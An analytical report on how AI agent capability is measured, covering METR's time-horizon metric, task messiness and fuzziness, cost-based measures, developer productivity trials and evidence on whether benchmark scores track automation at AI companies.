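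The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. METR timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. Few engineers want to spend weeks on a test task without AI help, and Epoch AI has no measured human times for MirrorCode.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

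The growth rate is better established than any one model's horizon. If the suite contains unusually easy eight-hour tasks, they raise the estimates for all the strong models together, which leaves the trend much the same. In the original paper, the horizon's estimated doubling time between 2019 and 2025 was 207 days, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR's human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of its own peers. This is a serious problem for judging whether a horizon is four hours or six. It matters less for the trend, because task lengths differ by a factor of about 10,000 and random timing errors are small by comparison. A systematic error in the lengths of the longest tasks would distort the trend more. In a later note for METR, Thomas Kwa reports a colleague's warning that if METR has misjudged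 those lengths, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

At least one bias makes agents look worse than they are. METR discards failed human attempts when it averages how long a task takes, and on the longer tasks people often failed more than half the time. If someone gives up after ten hours, the task may take longer than that, but the average leaves this attempt out. The task therefore looks shorter than it is, and so does the time horizon of an agent that completes it.

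### What an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean

METR gives three reasons why an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't do eight hours of an experienced professional's work: the people it timed had little context, the tasks come from a few fields, and they are cleaner than most work.

Context can greatly affect how long a task takes. Kwa and colleagues compared maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories with outside contractors on five of its real issues, and the maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast. One issue required adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer finished it in five minutes and a contractor in 93, while the agents never fully succeeded in about 30 attempts. That failure is about what the agents' time horizons predicted if the task's length is the contractor's time, but it would be surprising if the length is the maintainer's five minutes, because the models could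 do much longer tasks.

The ratio of contractor time to maintainer time probably shrinks on longer jobs, because a newcomer has to learn the code only once. The contractors took 14 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on the five-minute issues but only about five and a half times as long on a 20-minute one. There are too few issues to convert an eight-hour horizon into a particular number of maintainer hours.

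Differences between fields can be even larger. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for work done by looking at a screen and using a mouse were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived images poorly. At that ratio, an eight-hour software horizon corresponds to about 5 to 12 minutes of screen work. Models have improved at using computers since that 2025 comparison, but a support firm whose old ticketing program has no command line would still need to know the horizon for screen work.

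The suite's tasks are also well specified, and a program can score them, while most jobs involve other people and results that a program can't score. METR has found that agents do substantially worse under holistic grading. None of the tasks includes a multi-turn conversation with a person, so it is unclear what a horizon of several months would mean. Kwa points out that it could describe an agent that works for months with regular feedback from a manager, or one that needs no manager.

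A 50% chance of success is also too low for much work. Some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, for example because mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no broken ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

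### Messier tasks of the same length

Kwa and colleagues tested one way that task length might be an inadequate measure. They listed 16 features that make real work messier than a typical test, including a limited resource that the agent can use up, mistakes it can't undo, an environment that changes by itself, and a need to coordinate in real time. Two contractors and a researcher labelled the tasks, and each task got one point for every feature it had.

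Even the messiest of Kwa and colleagues' tasks were fairly tidy. The tasks averaged 3.2 points out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8, whereas they estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length predicted. Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8.1 percentage points, so if two equally long tasks differed by three points, their success rates would differ by about 24 percentage points. This pattern can't hold at every level of messiness, because a research paper with 15 points would have a predicted success rate 96 percentage points below that of an average task, which for most agents would be less than zero.

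Kwa and colleagues chose the features partly because they expected them to be hard for the models of the time, so the effect might have been smaller with a more neutral list.

Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half of the suite. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier half.

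That is good evidence against the idea that agents were improving only on the tidiest problems. But it provides very little evidence about fuzzy work, because a program scored every task in both halves. A task with a changing environment and a scarce resource is messy, but it isn't fuzzy if a program can check the result.

### Is human time a sufficient measure of difficulty?

Human time is sufficient, in the statistical sense, if nothing else about a task helps much to predict its difficulty:

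difficulty = f(human time) + a small random error

If an agent's success rate depended only on task length, it would be about the same on clean and fuzzy two-hour tasks, and an evaluator could use whichever were easier to grade.

Across tasks that take a person anywhere from seconds to hours, length accounts for roughly four-fifths of the variation in average success rates, but it explains much less among tasks of similar length. METR originally estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, which take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

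If every one of those tasks had really given GPT-5 a 50% chance, six runs would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks:

2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03

The actual share was about two-thirds, so factors other than length determined most of the outcomes in that range. Messiness accounts for about a quarter of the variation that length leaves unexplained.

Fuzziness is probably another part. Evaluators tend to leave fuzzy tasks out of the suite because they are hard to grade, a problem that messiness doesn't create. If those tasks are also harder for agents than clean ones of the same length, the suite will overstate how long a task agents can handle in ordinary work.

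Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of clean two-hour tasks, such as fixing a fault in the refund page, and 30% of fuzzy ones, such as making a section of the manual clearer. Suppose also that 90% of a benchmark's two-hour tasks are clean, but only 40% of the support firm's two-hour jobs are.

Suite: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%

Firm: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%

The agent is equally capable in both cases. At the firm, its horizon is two hours, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. On the suite, it succeeds at 75% of two-hour tasks, so its horizon is longer, about seven hours with the same slope as before (β = 0.86).

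The argument depends on fuzzy tasks being harder for agents than clean tasks of the same length, and some direct evidence suggests they are. In TasteVal, models were about half as efficient on the same research tasks when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score, although the sample was too small to be conclusive. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The last two results show that models are weak at some work that requires judgement, but don't compare that work with clean tasks of the same length.

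The bias may also persist, because developers can train on anything a program can grade. Kwa thinks METR could avoid overstating real performance only by making its tasks more realistic than the ones developers train on, and he considers such tasks hard to make.

### A lower level or a slower rate

Leaving out fuzzy tasks makes the horizon too long, but doesn't necessarily make it grow too fast. If the horizon for the firm's work is always 3.5 times shorter than the suite's, the two double at the same rate, and the firm's reaches each length later. A factor of 3.5 is about 1.8 doublings, so if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the delay is about six and a half months.

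A mistake about the growth rate changes a forecast much more than a mistake about the starting horizon. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the horizon starts at o1's 39 minutes and doubles every 218 days, reaching one month of working time (167 hours) after about 4.8 years. If the true starting horizon is half as long, this takes another 0.6 years, and if the true doubling time is twice as long, it takes another 4.8 years.

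The rate would be wrong if agents were improving faster on clean tasks than on fuzzy ones. Suppose the clean horizon doubles every four months and the fuzzy one every eight. After two years, the clean horizon would have grown 64-fold and the fuzzy one eightfold. Such a difference could arise if developers mostly train models on work that a program can check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, but cautioned that the estimate uses easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement.

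The growth rate could also be wrong even if agents improved equally fast on both kinds of task. A ten-minute job is often clean, while a three-month project probably includes much planning and negotiation that nobody can score. If the share of fuzzy work rises with length in real jobs but not in the suite, the suite becomes less representative as the horizon grows. The measured horizon would then exceed the real one by more each year.

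The choice of tasks can affect the rate more directly. When METR enlarged its suite in early 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Most of the models were the same, but the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for recent ones. The new figure is within the old one's margin of error, so the change doesn't show that the old one was wrong.

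Data from inside AI companies suggests that the two rates may differ. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents at Google succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes. His figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark gave horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

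Much of that difference in level could come from context, if the companies' estimates reflect the time their own researchers would take. METR's maintainers were up to 18 times as fast as its contractors. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts, which a constant difference in context can't explain.

A change in the tasks might explain it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers have been giving agents longer and higher-level work. If the two-hour tasks they assign have also become harder since the spring, a better agent could have the same success rate. OpenAI found that success generally rose from January to July within several ranges of task length, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier sorted and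 judged the tasks, which adds uncertainty. A few months of this data can't establish a long-run rate, but they are a good reason not to assume that real work follows the benchmark trend.

### Recording more than one attribute

Besides how long each task takes a human, evaluators could record the cost of the labour, what someone would pay for the result, and how much information a person has to give an AI when they do the task together. They could then check which attributes predict success and look for patterns in the errors. For example, if agents keep failing two-hour tasks whose requirements emerged in conversation, evaluators should also record whether a task needs conversation.

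A plausible attribute can turn out not to predict a model's success. SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of freelance programming jobs, includes the price clients paid for each job. OpenAI found that price didn't correlate with success, even though it should roughly reflect the engineer's hours, and Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why.

The effects of the attributes would also be hard to separate. In METR's suite, longer tasks tend to be messier, and very few short tasks have high messiness scores. In an analysis of 228 tasks, an effect of messiness could easily be mistaken for an effect of length, or the reverse. Adding eight more attributes would make their effects even harder to separate, and a forecast fitted to all of them might fail as soon as the kind of work changed.

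Measuring tasks by how long they take people also makes it easier to compare the suite's tasks with ordinary work. Most people can guess whether a job in their office takes an hour or a week, but few could rate it on eight separate scales.

It seems better to try a more modest version, in which evaluators report separate results for clean and fuzzy tasks at each length and readers weight them to match their own work, as in the example of the support firm. This needs only one extra attribute, but it also needs enough fuzzy tasks, about 80 to measure a success rate near 30% to within 10 percentage points. If grading takes 5% of the time a human needs to do the task, grading 80 two-hour tasks takes a manageable eight hours per model, but grading 80 week-long tasks takes 160 hours. Collecting the tasks would be easier if organizations recorded their requests before starting work, but someone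 would still have to find out what share of a typical job is fuzzy.

### Measuring cost instead of time

Another proposal keeps a single scale but replaces human time with the combined cost of the people and AI that do a task. If an engineer spends six hours at $100 an hour and uses $150 of AI, the task costs $750.

Measuring tasks by cost instead of length solves several practical problems. Engineers could use agents as they normally do, so they would be easier to recruit for long tasks. A project that involves five people and two rounds of review would have one total cost, whereas it is unclear whose hours should count towards its length. Cost also partly adjusts for skill, because an expert's hour usually costs more than a beginner's.

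The time horizon ignores the time people spend checking an agent's work. METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to assess an agent's attempt at one of their issues. If an agent succeeds half the time, they will assess two attempts per success on average, which takes seven minutes. A maintainer who could fix the issue in five minutes would save time by doing so, even if the agent were free. On a 20-minute issue, the agent would save 13 minutes. The cost of running the model matters less in such cases. In the original study, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have cost.

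The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's early attempt to measure progress in money. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a human and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that people spend about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed.

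Six models could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. Contributors told METR that most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work. The human cost in this test includes those failures, whereas METR's time horizon counts only the time spent on successful attempts. Cost seems the more realistic measure for research, where most ideas fail.

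The main objection is that AI prices fall, so a task's cost doesn't stay fixed. Suppose that a year later the $750 job takes two hours of the engineer's time and $100 of AI, for a total of $300. The job is no easier than it was, but it is now lower on the scale, and a job that costs $750 by then is probably harder than the original one. Adjusting for AI prices doesn't solve this, because the agent also now does four hours of work that the engineer used to do.

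The proposed answer is to keep dated baskets of tasks. Evaluators would price one basket in the second quarter of 2026 and another in early 2027, then report results on each separately. A "$750 task" would always mean one that cost $750 when its basket was made. This keeps each scale fixed, but results on the 2026 basket can't be compared directly with results on the 2027 basket. To connect them, evaluators could include some of the same tasks in both baskets and price them each time, much as statisticians link price indices when shopping habits change.

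Dated baskets don't help when the standard for finished work is unclear. One manager might accept a product manual after $800 of work, while another might ask for three more drafts and spend $5,000. Both figures would be accurate, but the difference would reflect the managers' standards rather than the difficulty of writing a manual. Evaluators must still agree on what counts as finished before they can price the task.

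## Whether the scores track the automation of real work

A firm that has decided what counts as a finished manual can score agents on writing one, but it must still work out what the scores mean for its staff. Suppose one agent completes 40% of a test's tasks and another completes 20%. The firm could choose the better scorer, assuming that scores rank agents by usefulness. It could plan to hand over 40% of its work, assuming that the score gives the share of work agents can take on. Or, if the best score a year ago was 20%, it could expect agents to do about twice as much of its work as they did then, assuming that automation rises with scores.

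A test can be reliable for one of these uses and misleading for another. Suppose three successive agents score 20%, 40% and 80% but can take over only 2%, 4% and 8% of the firm's work. The scores rank the agents correctly and show that each can do twice as much of the work as the one before, but they overstate the share each can take over by a factor of ten.

### Ranking agents and estimating the share of work

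Scores seem to rank agents fairly well when the gaps between them are large. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 leads its predecessors on both the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index and the coding tasks of FrontierCode, even though the two tests cover different work and use different grading methods. Small gaps are less reliable. In METR's study with maintainers, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on almost the same number of issues, but GPT-5's code was substantially worse. A firm choosing between two leading agents would probably learn more by trying both on a few of its own jobs than by comparing their scores.

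The share of work automated is much harder to infer from a score. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the freelance projects and none of Epoch AI's in-house tasks to the standard Epoch expects of employees. Results also vary widely within one company. In its November update, OpenAI reports that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the software that serves models to users.

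Agents' average success rate on a team's tasks therefore depends on the team's mix of work. If 80% of the tasks were monitoring and 20% were writing serving code, agents would succeed at 68% of them. With the proportions reversed, they would succeed at 36%.

Counting the hours that agents work doesn't give the share either. OpenAI found that its agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. High-level planning was only a small part of the agents' work.

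Whether automation rises along with scores is the most important question for forecasts, and answering it requires measurements of real work at different times.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR ran the best-known experiment between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and outside experts had predicted savings of 38% to 39%, according to 3Blue1Brown's *METR*, a profile of the organization.

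The tools in that trial are now well over a year old, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents, but it is still a useful warning about test scores. In an essay on AI coding tools, Dubach notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of the time, had a time horizon of about an hour. It could therefore complete hour-long test tasks about half the time, yet tools of its generation slowed experts down on their own projects.

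METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new developers (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of the keenest users declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20 hours.

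If developers hold back a few such tasks, a trial can miss most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has eight five-hour tasks on which AI saves 10%, and two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each. AI reduces the whole workload from 80 hours to 40. If the developer submits only the eight shorter tasks, the trial measures a saving of 10% instead of 50%.

Some developers also did unrelated work while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. Some never finished the tasks they had to do without AI. If those were the longest tasks, leaving them out made work without AI look faster than it was.

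In February 2026, METR announced that it would change the design. It was considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and trials in which each developer uses AI on every task or on none. Developers in such a trial couldn't hold back only the tasks that suit AI, but even more of them might refuse to join. METR also planned to study records of ordinary work, improve its questionnaires, and try giving developers fixed tasks instead of letting them choose.

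Between the two trials, the best models' time horizons rose from about one hour to several, and the estimate for the returning developers changed from a slowdown to a speedup. Scores and usefulness both rose, but these data are not enough to determine whether they rose at the same rate.

### More code than finished software

Studies that use company records don't have to persuade people to work without AI, but they usually measure output instead of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted didn't rise.

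This is good evidence that the extra code wasn't mostly rubbish. But developers who have to produce twice as many pull requests can also split their work into smaller ones. The steady share of reversions is only partly reassuring, because if the number of pull requests doubles, so does the number reverted. And a firm may keep code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that, in a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would involve 2.8/1.3, or about 2.2, times as much coding activity as before. Some of that activity may have made the releases better, but the small effect on downloads suggests that the amount of useful software reaching users didn't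 increase as much as coding activity did.

Anthropic has an even larger figure for code, with its typical engineer merging eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

Kwa (2026) argues that the eightfold increase still implies a large gain. If each line is as good and concise as before 2025, every standard economic model Kwa considered predicts that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. The arithmetic is plausible, since output would double even if it grew only with the cube root of the amount of code (8^(1/3) = 2). The assumption about code quality is harder to accept, because little of the extra activity in Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study reached users. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

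### When AI changes which tasks people do

Productivity figures can also differ because they measure different things. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026), METR distinguishes three measures of uplift, the factor by which AI improves someone's productivity. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people can do the work they did before they had AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster they do their current work than they could without AI. Uplift in value is how much AI increases the value of their work.

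The three can differ widely if people switch to work that AI has made faster. Suppose a developer at the support firm spends 40 hours a week fixing bugs and writing sales reports for managers. AI doesn't help with the bugs, but it cuts the time for a report from ten hours to one.

| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Number per week before AI | Number per week with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
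| Bug fix | 2 | 2 | 15 | 10 |
| Sales report | 10 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

The old week's 40 hours of work would take 31 hours with AI, while the new week's 40 hours of work would take 220 hours without it. To find the uplift in value, suppose a bug fix is worth $200, the first report $1,000, and the other 19 reports $5,000 in total, because managers need each extra report less. The value of the developer's weekly output then rises from $4,000 to $8,000.

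Uplift on old tasks: 40 / 31 ≈ 1.3

Uplift in value: 8,000 / 4,000 = 2

Uplift on new tasks: 220 / 40 = 5.5

PulseAugur's *METR paper differentiates AI productivity uplift across old, new, and value-based tasks* gives the same general order and notes the parallel with price indices in economics. Uplift on old tasks is the lowest because it leaves out the benefit of switching. Uplift on new tasks is the highest because it counts every report as ten hours of work, although the firm would never have paid for 200 hours of reports.

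The share of work that agents do has the same problem. The firm still employs the developer for 40 hours a week, but AI seems to be doing most of its development work when work is measured by how long people would need without AI, because reports make up 200 of the 220 hours. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog made this objection to "fraction of work done by AIs" as a measure, saying that it ignores how AI changes what a company does.

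Tests made from past jobs, including the freelance projects, can't include the 19 extra reports, because nobody commissioned them before AI made them cheap. Even a perfectly representative sample of last year's work could therefore underestimate an agent's value, and a sample of this year's work could overestimate it.

In a METR survey, 349 technical workers gave a median estimate of 1.4 to 2 times for the change in the value of their work. Value is the most relevant of the three measures, but METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these self-reported gains. Developers in its first trial had expected to save time but were slowed down.

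### Scores and automation inside AI companies

AI companies offer the most direct comparisons, because they have both the best agents and records of the work. OpenAI estimates how long its agents' real research tasks would take a person and how often the agents succeed.

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 | Implied doubling time of the horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
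| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 4.0 months |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.3 months |

The last column isn't OpenAI's. It comes from applying METR's curve to the success rates, with the same slope as in the earlier examples (β = 0.86). For the shorter tasks, the growth in the horizon over the seven months is:

exp[(ln(0.77/0.23) − ln(0.54/0.46)) / 0.86] ≈ 3.4

That is about 1.8 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. This doubling time is surprisingly close to the 3.6 months in METR's latest benchmark results. But on the same curve, the October horizon on OpenAI's own tasks is about two and a half hours, while GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about a working week. Some of this gap is probably because OpenAI's researchers know their own systems.

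On these figures, the benchmark greatly overstates the length of task an agent can handle at OpenAI but gets the growth about right. Naam reached a more pessimistic conclusion about growth from OpenAI's data, but he looked at the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, and at the months from June to October. Both could be right if most of the improvement came before June, or if agents got better at hard tasks without becoming much more reliable on easy ones. The data can't settle the question, because the estimates cover only seven months and the tasks changed as researchers grew more ambitious.

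For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR examined the company between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It had access to internal surveys, figures on computing power and unreleased models' benchmark scores, and it interviewed about 15 staff. METR's main conclusion, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

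METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae, again with great uncertainty. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because spending also pays for experiments and staff, but the size of AI's contribution is still unclear.

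The assessment uses scores to measure the effect of automation, so it can't independently show that scores track automation. Its main evidence is an index that Anthropic calculates from benchmark results, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The index would also have sped up if Anthropic had only become better at training models for checkable tasks. METR lists the focus on such tasks as a reason its estimate may be too high. uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints METR's summary in German, also says the estimate may be too low because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

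The staff's own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as double what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, and in May it had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

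A twelvefold gain for individuals could still fit with a doubled pace for the company. If staff became 12 times as fast at a share f of their work and no faster at the rest, the overall speedup would be:

1 / (1 − f + f/12)

This equals 2 when f is about 0.55, so a company could be 12 times as fast at more than half its work and still be only twice as fast overall. The staff may also have been thinking of tasks they would never have attempted without AI, such as the developer's 20 reports.

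OpenAI used a better question, asking its researchers what they would give up to keep coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, 60% of a team with agents produces as much as the whole team without them, so agents multiply output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The trade was hypothetical, but the implied factor is much closer to METR's estimate for Anthropic than to 12.

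Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

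The November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers only public models, while Anthropic's researchers use unreleased ones. Scores on public models can therefore lag behind automation in the companies that build them, even if they are well ahead of automation elsewhere. METR's figure for the acceleration includes unreleased models, which is why it is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5.

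### Tests may leave out the hard parts

One explanation for the gap between high scores and modest economic effects is that a test starts after someone has done the hardest part of the job, which is deciding what the problem is, gathering the relevant files and choosing a standard for success. At work, this can take longer than everything that follows. Developers also train models on tasks that programs can grade, so agents may improve fastest at the part that was already easiest to hand over. The remaining work then limits how much faster the whole job gets. If an agent instantly does the work that used to take half of a project's time, the project is finished only twice as fast.

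If this is right, agents should do much worse on intermediate tasks than on complete versions of the same tasks, and they should improve more slowly on the intermediate ones.

The evidence for worse performance is strong. On HiL-Bench's database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell by more than half when it had to ask for missing information. METR's staff had models design evaluations for them and found none of the results useful. Designing an evaluation involves deciding what to measure, which is the kind of work that most tests don't require of the agent.

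The evidence that AI improves more slowly at work that is harder to verify is mixed. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not have accelerated as much on harder-to-verify work. But when TasteVal withheld the score from agents, the newer model's lead over the older one was about as large as when they could see it.

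OpenAI's breakdown by type of work also complicates the explanation. Agents succeeded far less often at writing code for serving models, much of which a program can check, than at monitoring training runs, which seems to call for more judgement. The coding tasks may simply have been longer, but the parts of a job that agents fail at aren't always the ones that are difficult to grade.

### Nearly acceptable work may save little time

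Another explanation is that an agent's work has little value until someone can use it without redoing it. Suppose a person needs ten hours to do a job and one hour to check an agent's attempt at it. If the attempt is unacceptable, the person has to do the whole job themselves. Suppose also that the result must meet 20 independent criteria, as in the earlier support system example.

| Average mark | Chance that the result is acceptable | Expected human time | Change from ten hours |
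| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1% | 10.9 hours | 9% longer |
| 90% | 12% | 9.8 hours | 2% shorter |
| 95% | 36% | 7.4 hours | 26% shorter |
| 99% | 82% | 2.8 hours | 72% shorter |

An agent that scores 80% wastes time here. Raising its score to 90% saves almost no time, while the last few points save most of a day. This would explain how scores can rise for years with little economic effect. It may also help explain the slowdown in METR's first trial, since developers had to read AI suggestions that they couldn't always use.

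For intermediate tasks, the explanation implies that partial-credit scores will rise long before agents save much time, that all-or-nothing scores will be a better guide to automation, and that automation will arrive suddenly, one kind of job at a time. Epoch's results fit this well. The best models met 65% of its rubric items without producing anything it would accept, but Epoch partly automated its chart-making once the charts were usually acceptable. The jump between two successive models on the freelance projects also fits.

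Developers' complaints support the same conclusion. Dubach reports that in a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 66% named output that was "almost right but not quite" as their top frustration with AI tools.

But people often repair a result instead of starting again. By METR's rough estimate, code that passed the tests but wasn't fit to merge still saved about two-thirds of the work. Anson Ho, by contrast, would rather have rewritten the AI's newsletter article than corrected its many small faults. The threshold matters most where faults are hard to find or spread through the whole result. Evaluators could measure the remaining work directly by recording how long an expert needs to make each result acceptable.

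The threshold is also hard to separate from the missing parts of the job, because a nearly acceptable result often fails on an unwritten requirement. One way to tell them apart is to give the agent the missing information. On HiL-Bench's database tasks, agents usually succeeded once they had it. But in Epoch's graphic design task, the agent already had many examples of the house style and still crammed in too much.

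### Firms may be slow to reorganize

Perhaps agents can already do much more than firms ask of them. A firm whose developers write twice as much code needs more people to review it and decide what to build next. Firms also have to give agents access to their records and decide who is responsible when an agent pays the wrong refund. A firm could have an excellent agent for years before making these changes. The newsletter fasterplease, in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, argues that a new record for autonomy won't by itself persuade American companies to hand work over to agents.

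Some people use AI far more than others with the same tools. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, while researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Since September, usage had grown by 105% at the 90th percentile and 62% at the median.

Older records from Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, show how much caution remains. Anthropic, as quoted by Ftrain, reports that only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes, at a time when Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly, partly because users interrupt the agent and it stops to ask questions.

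The evidence on intermediate tasks favours the missing parts of jobs and the threshold of acceptance over slow adoption. If slow adoption were the main explanation, agents should already do well on intermediate tasks taken from real firms, but they mostly don't. Epoch was keen to automate its work and gave agents the context a new employee would get, but they still fell short of its standard. OpenAI's researchers are not reluctant users either, and their agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

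Slow adoption explains the coding studies better. In Demirer, Musolff and Yang's results, the code was written but most of it hadn't led to more releases, and a model with a higher test score wouldn't have gotten it reviewed or brought it users. If reorganization is the obstacle, the same model should become more useful as firms adapt to it. This is hard to test because a better model arrives every few months.

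### Tests can also understate what agents do

Many people who use agents every day think test scores understate what agents can do. Many coding benchmarks allow only a few dollars per task, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI's researchers spend in a day. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, puts the gap in computing power between AI companies and other users at something like 10,000 times. That is a loose guess, but the budget clearly matters on some tasks. Claude Opus 4.7's near-perfect copy of gotree in MirrorCode cost far more than those coding benchmarks would allow.

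However, money helps only if the agent spends it, and the agents in ProgramBench and the Claude agents in the shadow evaluations mostly stopped early.

The lack of human help is probably a bigger reason for low scores. OpenAI's agents completed four-to-eight-hour tasks with some human intervention, and a test that forbids help would count many of these as failures. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and less by contributing on its own. The largest measured effects of agents on real work therefore come from agents working with people, which most tests leave out.

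An agent can save people a lot of time even if its score is low. Suppose an agent fails every ten-hour job when it works alone, but would succeed at each one if a person spent an hour correcting it. It would score zero on a test that allows no help, even though using it at work would save nine hours per job. A test that allows help has to record how much people gave, because their time reduces the saving and an expert's corrections may contain the hardest part of the job.

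The fixed-task experiment on METR's list could measure both an agent's score and the time it saves people. Some people would do a set of intermediate tasks alone and others would do them with the agent, while the agent also attempted them by itself. Evaluators could then see whether people saved the most time on the tasks where the agent scored highest by itself. The tasks would need to be new to everyone, or some people would already know the unwritten requirements. Because the evaluator would choose the tasks, the experiment would miss any work that people take on only because they have an agent.
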